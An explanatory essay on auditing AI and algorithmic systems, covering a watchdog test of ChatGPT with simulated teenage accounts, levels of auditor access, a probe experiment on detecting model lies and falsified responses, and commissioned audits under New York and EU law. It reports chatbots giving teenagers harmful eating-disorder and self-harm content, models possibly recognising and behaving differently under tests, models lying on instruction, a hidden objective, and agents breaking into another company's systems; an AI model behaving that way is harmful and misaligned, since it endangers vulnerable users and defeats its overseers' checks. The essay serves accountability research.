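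Despite these limits, the test shows that a user who has told OpenAI that she is 13 can get a list of drugs that induce vomiting by asking a single question. The group maintains that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". By that standard, one authentic answer is enough and the percentage hardly matters. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. That is a good reason not to use these figures to rank ChatGPT against its rivals, but it doesn't account for the answers ChatGPT gave.

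### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

The 41% also depends on how the researchers defined a harmful answer. According to Tech Times UK, they counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal. An answer with enabling information still counted as harmful if it also included warnings or crisis line numbers. In one case ChatGPT wrote that it could not create menus designed around very low calorie limits, and then supplied "hypothetical" examples, including one for a day with no calories.

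Most people would probably call that harmful, even with the disclaimer. A "final goodbye" letter to parents, written as a fiction exercise for homework, is harder to classify, because the teenager using it could be planning suicide or really writing a story. A panel that excluded fiction would report a lower rate of harmful answers from the same transcripts. Publishing the transcripts lets readers apply their own standard, and having two people mark each answer separately shows how much the result depends on the marker.

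A larger test left less of this judgement to the testers. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers in August. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology. Before the mental health tests began, three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. Deciding the right answer in advance stops a tester from adjusting the standard after seeing the reply. However, the institute acknowledges that it did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

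Testers' interests can affect such choices. The Center for Countering Digital Harm campaigns for regulation and, according to Newsroom America, says its earlier research on ChatGPT is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. That gives it an interest on the other side, though it still gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

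### The same test on a different account

Both groups also checked whether ChatGPT warned parents when a child appeared to be in danger, and their results are hard to reconcile. The institute's testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of these parents received an alert. The study's only four alerts went to the parents of accounts that the testers had been using for weeks. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is.

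OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that much of the testing may have finished too early. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

In the October test, the accounts had been linked for at least a day. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an account does not always need weeks of history to trigger one. But the American and Canadian parents received nothing, even though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test, so a recent link can't explain every missing alert. The institute tested only from the San Francisco area. Perhaps the alerts work differently by country, or the difference was due to chance.

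OpenAI's software flags a conversation and then a human reviewer decides whether to contact the parent, but an outsider sees only whether an email arrives. A test with four accounts therefore cannot show which step failed. Finding out would require the company's own records, which is one argument for giving auditors deeper access.

The episode also shows why personalised systems are hard to test. A new account has no past conversations for the chatbot to draw on, while a real teenager may have months of them. The sock puppets were also registered with teenagers' birth dates, so their results reveal little about children who lie about their age when they sign up. When the institute registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13, the accounts never switched to the teenage mode. Recruiting real teenagers would solve much of this, but no responsible researcher would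 ask a distressed child to try to obtain a suicide note.

### Models that change between tests

An audit describes a product on particular dates, and companies change their products often. The institute repeated its July and August prompts after the teenage mode launched to see what had changed. With the tutoring feature switched off, ChatGPT completed about 80% of homework assignments before the launch and 100% (80 of 80) afterwards. But the institute notes that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model over the same weeks. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped to separate the effects of the teenage mode from those of a model update, since a new model would probably have affected adults as well.

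Comparisons between years are less reliable. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, as it was then called, judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT answers harmful, or 53%, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. The figure was 41% in 2026, but the tests differed too much to show whether ChatGPT became safer. The researchers sent the 2025 prompts through the programming interface, not the consumer app, and Cantor and colleagues found dangerous answers more than five times as common by that route. The questions also changed, from a separate list of 20 prompts for each fictional teenager in the earlier study (Education Week, 2025) to the same 30 questions for every account in 2026.

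Comparing two models directly on the same questions is fairer, but it still needs a large enough sample. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* covers another of the group's tests, which put the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The group judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. If we treat the two sets of answers as separate random samples, the 95% interval for the difference in harmful answers runs from about 3 percentage points lower for GPT-5 to about 22 points higher, so the test was too small to show that the newer model gives harmful answers more often. The 99% in the headline is the share of GPT-5's answers that invited the user to continue. The share for GPT-4o was 9%, and that gap is too large to be explained by chance.

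A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Some cars have been designed to do this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than in laboratory tests. Volkswagen later admitted that it had installed software to detect official tests. A chatbot might do something similar without anyone designing it to. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave language models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, not far below the human score of 0.92.

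If a model can recognise tests, it is unclear which way this would bias the simulated teenager results. The model may respond more cautiously when a message looks like a test, in which case 41% is too low. Or it may treat an artificial question as harmless and answer more freely than it would answer a frightened child. Testers can make their messages harder to recognise as tests by including the spelling mistakes and changes of subject found in real ones, but they would need some real conversations to work from.

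### The rules against testing

Outside auditors often have to break a company's rules to do their work. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users from automatically extracting its chatbot's output or bypassing its safety measures. Taken literally, the ban on bypassing safety measures would cover much of the second round of the October test. Social networks commonly ban false accounts and scraping, and two of the audit designs that Sandvig and colleagues described would violate those bans.

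For years American researchers also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access, and it lets companies sue. If breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised, creating a fake profile for a study could be a federal crime. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, and it doesn't clearly extend to testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

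Civil lawsuits remain a risk. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the company hiQ probably did not violate the computer misuse law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court held that hiQ had nevertheless breached its contract with LinkedIn. An auditor who has accepted a company's terms of use may face a similar claim.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group published reports on hate speech on the network. X accused it of scraping posts in breach of the site's terms and of using another organisation's login to reach data held by an analytics company. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The advertisers had left because of what the reports said, and Breyer would not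 let X use a contract claim to recover losses caused by speech. X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for auditors, but it rests on a California law against suits meant to silence critics, and a group without money for lawyers might have withdrawn its reports before a judge could rule.

Governments can add to the pressure. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the same group, who lives in the United States. A federal judge temporarily stopped the authorities from detaining him.

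Companies can also end a study without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect privacy. An official at the commission replied that the agreement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook banned the researchers even though they had recruited real users, an approach that Sandvig and colleagues saw as a way to avoid some of the legal problems.

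In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on privacy and disclosure. They also asked companies not to suspend those people's accounts without a fair process, in which independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers or hear appeals. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Many companies had already promised not to sue people who looked for security holes, but they often excluded people who looked for harmful answers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward hackers for reporting flaws, published a standard promise covering AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

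Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside testing. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica got the data it used for political campaigns from an academic's personality quiz, which had collected information on up to 87 million Facebook users. Scrapers can copy a chatbot's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon may claim to be a researcher, and publishing a way to bypass safeguards also reveals it to people who want to use it. These risks are good arguments for putting conditions on testing, but weaker arguments for terms that let a company choose which of its critics to ban. The European Union has already limited that choice by giving researchers a right to public data from the largest platforms.

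Exempting auditors' accounts from suspension can hide how a system treats ordinary users. OpenAI paused the Irish account because of what the supposed teenager was writing, and warned the parent. For a real child, that might have been the most useful thing the system did. If OpenAI had exempted the account because it belonged to a researcher, the test would have missed this response, and the company would also have known which account to watch. Auditors therefore need protection from lawsuits and lasting bans, but their test accounts should face the same automatic checks as everyone else's.

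## How much does an auditor gain from seeing inside the system?

An auditor would need access to OpenAI's own records to learn why two of the four parents in the October test received no alert. Companies resist giving auditors such access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, so it helps to know which audits need it.

### Levels of access

Chatbots and many other AI systems are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers, each doing simple calculations on the results of the one before. These calculations use weights, which are learned in training and stay the same from one use to the next. The numbers each layer calculates for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, a chatbot assigns a probability to every word that could come next and picks one.

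Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into four main kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input the auditor sends | Test questions, paired comparisons, attempts to provoke a failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or some of the activations | Searches that use the probabilities to get closer to a bad answer |
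| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Calculating which inputs cause failures, studying how the model represents a subject, retraining it to expose hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, the company's own test results and details of how it uses the system | Tracing a failure to a decision the developer made |

An auditor can have a lot of one kind of access and none of another. ProPublica, for example, had the COMPAS scores but not the model, while the reporters in Rotterdam had the model but not the results of past investigations.

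A company can give auditors white-box access without handing over its model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that it could keep the model on its own computers and run the auditors' analyses there, or let auditors work on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Working on the premises doesn't guarantee access to the model, however. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices, but they could not query the main model involved.

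### Does an audit have to explain the system?

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts far more possible messages than anyone could send, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they are especially likely to miss failures that only a strange input triggers. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, then repeat the step until the model gives one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, used inputs found this way on models with public weights.

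Critics of audits done only from outside argue that an auditor can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. They also argue that a company that knows the test questions can fix the system's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer. Outputs also give engineers few clues about how to repair a fault.

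Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Testing may find cases where it does, but can't rule them out. Showing that the chatbot's activations contain no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect, so an auditor who finds no such information may have looked for it in the wrong way.

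Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied on the blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil uses all the available historical data, rather than guessed inputs, to see how a system treated actual people. In O'Neil's view, an audit succeeds if it shows that a group fared badly, as Black patients did under a health care algorithm from Optum. Finding the faulty component is a task for engineers, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find only faults that could be repaired. O'Neil considers explanations of how algorithms "think" almost always nonsense.

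Part of this dispute is about words. Casper and colleagues count information about how a company uses its system as outside-the-box access. O'Neil's historical data would mostly count as this, so O'Neil is defending more than the black-box access they criticise. O'Neil gets the data from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on it, while the testers who posed as teenagers had no such data.

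The two sides also have different failures in mind. O'Neil mainly asks whether harm happened and how often. A hiring tool may have screened thousands of real applicants, and a common harm will show up in those decisions. Casper and colleagues mainly ask whether harm can happen and what would cause it. An unreleased chatbot has no history to examine, and a dangerous reply to one bizarre message may never appear in any log.

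Casper and colleagues worry that a system that passes every test may still have biased underlying reasoning, but O'Neil doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system keeps passing a good set of tests. O'Neil seems right about the people already in the records, since they are no worse off for reasoning that never affected a decision. But the test results may not hold for different applicants or a new version of the model, so the auditor would have to test again or understand the system well enough to predict what it will do.

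Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, and the same methods work however the system is built. Less convincingly, they add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

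Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) point out in *Fade to grey* that auditors who work from outputs usually do so because the company gives them no choice. They warn that more access can make an auditor easier to deceive, because a company that supplies more information has more opportunities to falsify it. They cite research showing that a company could hand over a doctored data sample that passes a fairness test and that the auditor can't distinguish from an honest one. O'Neil's method has the same problem unless someone with legal powers can collect the records directly. Le Merrer and Tredan want auditors to assume as little as possible about the system and to have legal means of checking whatever the company discloses.

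### An experiment on what access is worth

There is some direct evidence that access helps. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective that the researchers had given it, while a team that could only send it messages did not. Goyal and colleagues asked how much each kind of access helps, and whether an auditor without it could compensate in other ways.

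The researchers simulated three audits. In each, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do the job. They varied three resources: how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries or responses it could use, and its size, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times to allow for chance.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

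fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Suppose a model decides loan applications, outputting 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. It approves 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B. The average outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. This measure doesn't account for whether the applicants would have repaid, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove discrimination.

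The example also shows why the number of queries matters. If the true approval rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and an auditor tests only two applicants from each group, each average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the estimated gap can never be the true 0.2. It will be 0.5 about half the time, 0 about a third of the time, and 1 otherwise. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 0.1, which is half the true gap. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 4,800 applicants from each group.

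Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on invented data and deliberately gave them a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models and tested it on 253 others. The probe could make between four and 100 queries for each estimate. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the activations of three layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

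The second audit looked for cheating. A lender might answer an auditor's question about a rejected applicant with the model's response to a similar applicant it had approved. The researchers trained another 1,500 small models and created false responses of this kind, choosing substitutes that the model had judged with similar confidence so that the swap would be hard to spot. They then tested whether the probe could tell honest responses from false ones.

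The third audit tried to detect lies by four language models with public weights: Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5, which have between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without them. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions, and was trained on between 100 and 3,000 conversations.

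The table gives the main results, which for the fairness gap are reductions in the average error. The other two audits use a detection score, the chance that the probe rates a random false response or lie as more suspicious than a random honest response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More queries or conversations | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
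| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with medium or large probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| False responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little help beyond the smallest probes | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations | Score rises by 0.13 with the first layer of activations and by 0.01 or less with each further one |

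Access hardly mattered for measuring the fairness gap, because the gap is calculated from outputs, which the auditor already has. But access was essential for catching false responses. A yes or no looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to, so a probe given only predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The raw score added 0.08, and the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the applicant that later layers lose.

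For lies, a single layer of activations provided nearly all the benefit. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. An auditor who can't see inside a model can therefore recover much of the loss by collecting 30 times as much data. How well extra data substitutes for access depends on the model, though. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where full access added 0.21.

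Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain on this basis. A company that refuses to reveal its model's activations might instead allow many more queries, which would suit an audit for discrimination. Even that would be a concession from a company like OpenAI, whose terms ban the automatic collection of outputs. But more queries would not replace access for an auditor who suspects the company of falsifying its yes-or-no answers.

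The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new tests included models that changed an answer under pressure, without any instruction to deceive. On those lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra data often lowered the scores, and so did extra access for some kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a 99% score for a lie detector that would miss the lies its users encounter.

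Simulated audits also give the auditor advantages that real audits don't. The researchers knew the right answer in every case and had over a thousand models with known fairness gaps to train on. A real auditor usually has one system with an unknown gap, and would subtract one group's average from the other's. With several thousand queries, that works well without any probe, which strengthens the finding that access matters little for this task. The charts comparing combinations of resources show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its test score, but an auditor who didn't know the answers couldn't identify that run. A better-designed probe, however, might achieve more with the same resources.

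The small models had only five inputs each, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a commercial hiring system. In the cheating test, the company falsified its response by swapping the applicant. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing activations to match the real applicant would be harder, but they didn't test this. They also didn't vary access to training data, documents or records of real use, which are the materials O'Neil relies on most.

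### What deployment records add

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of this kind, examines the health care algorithm that O'Neil mentions. American hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to find patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile case by case.

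The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records, insurance claims and laboratory results. They compared patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

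The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who sent it pairs of invented patients, identical except for race, would have found no difference in their scores. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with what later happened to real patients.

They could also find the cause, because they knew the developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse treatment by the health system. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their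 costs accurately.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation that used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, though people sometimes describe it as the result of giving the algorithm a better target. When the researchers trained new algorithms on different targets, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group changed less than in the simulation. It was 14.1% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

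The records also showed how doctors used the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human review, which companies often present as a safeguard, did very little to correct the bias.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the new target would produce fairer scores, but nobody had yet shown that any patient received better care as a result.

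Both sides of the 2024 dispute can claim support from this study. The researchers established the harm from outcomes, as O'Neil recommends, without examining the algorithm's calculations. But to explain the harm, they needed to know the algorithm's target and the data behind it, which is outside-the-box access. Without that explanation, the manufacturer might have tried to fix the inputs, even though removing race from them had already failed to prevent the bias.

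### What published code shows

Source code is another kind of outside-the-box access, and a company can publish it without revealing users' data. X released much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. Elon Musk promised that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested that promise on the 2025 version.

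The release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished timeline and worked backwards, following each decision to the code and data that produced it. They ignored code that the current timeline no longer used. They classed each remaining component by how much a reader could learn about it:

- Fully inspectable: both the rule and its settings are in the code. The main ranking system drops every post more than 48 hours old, for example.
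- Dependent on settings: the rule is visible, but X can change its strength elsewhere. Posts from accounts a viewer doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75, unless X has set another value.
- Interface only: the code sends a request to a model or service that X hasn't released, and receives an answer.
- Opaque: the code contains only a name. It refers to a list of "evergreen" posts, which may get extra routes to viewers, but nothing shows how X chooses them.

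They found 13 places where the working code depended on something missing from the release, including for the most important decisions. An unreleased model predicts how likely a viewer is to like a post, reply to it or react in other ways. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. But all 30 weights in the release are set to zero, so the code as published would give every post the same score. X keeps the real weights elsewhere.

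X's paid blue checkmark shows both the value and the limits of reading code. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 version. The ranking model still receives the account's checkmark status, but nobody can tell without the model whether a checkmark raises a post's score, lowers it or has no effect.

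Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok can label posts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. Consistent with this, no published filter or ranking rule uses the label. However, X can record how many posts of each kind it shows a particular user. That setting is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what it does with the records.

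The release still contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 timeline never uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who searched the files for suspicious rules could easily accuse X of a practice it had abandoned. Even the code that appears to be active may differ from what runs on X's servers. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version received only two substantial updates in the following two and a half years. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten system that X published separately in January 2026.

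They therefore present their 13 gaps as a list of things to request from X. To learn what a checkmark does, for instance, researchers could ask for the scores of matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off.

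## How far can audits be trusted when the company pays for them or sets the terms?

X decided which parts of its code outsiders could read. A company that brings in an auditor can likewise control access to its data, and it can often choose the auditor, set the question and decide how much of the findings to publish. An audit by an outside firm that the audited company selects and pays is called a commissioned audit.

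### What the paying company can control

HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the firm run by Cathy O'Neil. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue set the scope, handled public communication of the results, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

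ORCAA may have answered its question well, but an employer who heard only that an outside firm had audited HireVue would have learned nothing about the company's other assessments. Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

A company that controls which audits are published can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a careful auditor has a 20% chance of missing a fault in a hiring tool. A company that hires five such auditors, all working independently, has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. If it publishes that report and keeps the others private, readers will see a competent audit by an honest firm and wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't have the fault.

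Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other industries, where researchers have studied this for longer. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce worse audits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

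Commissioned audits can still be useful. A company that sells hiring software may want to find a fault before a rejected applicant sues over it, and it can give a hired auditor records that outsiders would not see. Lawmakers have tried to keep these advantages by requiring audits and setting some of the terms themselves.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine for a first violation is up to $500.

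The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the shares are 20% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 still complies with this law. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

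Employers that use the same tool may also rely on a single audit of their combined data, which can hide disparities at individual companies. For example, a tool might recommend 30% of men and 15% of women at one company, and the reverse at another, with 100 men and 100 women applying to each. The ratio between the combined recommendation rates for men and women would be exactly 1, even though the tool treated one sex much worse at each company.

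The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. But the employer or the maker still chooses and pays the auditor.

Few audits have reached the public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting audits, because New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets that test, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't.

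An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no tool to audit, has one that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. The published ratios are also likely to look better than the unpublished ones, because an employer that receives a bad result has an incentive to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't apply.

The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, has had the same difficulty. In a December 2025 review, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called its enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This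 suggests that the city had been missing most potential violations. It doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company may account for several of them.

The agency struggled most to identify violations when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those are the employers an inspector would most want to find. The agency also handled complaints badly, but handling them better would have a limited effect because applicants seldom know that software has screened them. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the agency agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

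### Yearly audits of the largest online services

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves less to the companies' discretion. The European Commission designates the services that its strictest rules cover, so a platform can't exempt itself. Each designated service must conduct a yearly assessment of the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 37 also requires it to pay for an independent audit of whether it has met its obligations.

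The service picks the auditor, within limits. The firm can't sell the service other work related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or the 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the service rejects a recommendation, it must explain why. The service must publish the audit and its response, but may remove confidential information.

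In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann are concerned more with the habits of the firms likely to win audit work than with dishonesty. Neither the DSA nor Britain's Online Safety Act prescribes a method for assessing an algorithm that changes constantly. Large traditional auditors may fill that gap with standard checklists, subcontractors and tight timetables, and the more probing methods that researchers have developed may disappear.

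At least one auditor ruled against its client in 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors. It argued that checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

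When a company pays its auditor, a negative finding is stronger evidence than a positive one. Suppose half of all services meet a certain duty, and a lenient auditor passes 95% of the services that meet it and 60% of those that don't. A pass then raises the probability that a service complies from 50% to only 61%. A fail raises the probability that it doesn't comply from 50% to 89%, because a lenient auditor rarely fails a service that complies.

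But FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, and Pornhub still hadn't introduced the checks. An auditor can't order a company to make changes, but the Commission can. It opened its own case against Pornhub in May 2025 and can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Compliance and safety

Pornhub's dispute with FTI also shows why a compliance audit can't establish whether people are safe. FTI was judging whether the site had met a legal duty. If Pornhub introduced age checks, it might pass, but the number of children who see pornography would depend on how many moved to other sites. FTI could be right that this possibility doesn't excuse Pornhub, even if Pornhub is right that some children would move. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to measure what children do before and after the checks are introduced.

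Scott and Jahangir likewise say that the 2026 filings as a whole don't establish whether companies are keeping their users safe. The filings' discussion of generative AI illustrates this. In 2025 most companies described it as an emerging threat, but in 2026 they discussed it under nearly every kind of harm. Google added the risks that people will use AI while thinking about suicide and self-harm, and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, wrote that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.

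Identifying a risk is a step towards reducing it, but does not measure the harm. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. An auditor could confirm every one of those labels and still not know what share of the AI-generated videos on TikTok was labelled, because nobody has published the number that TikTok missed.

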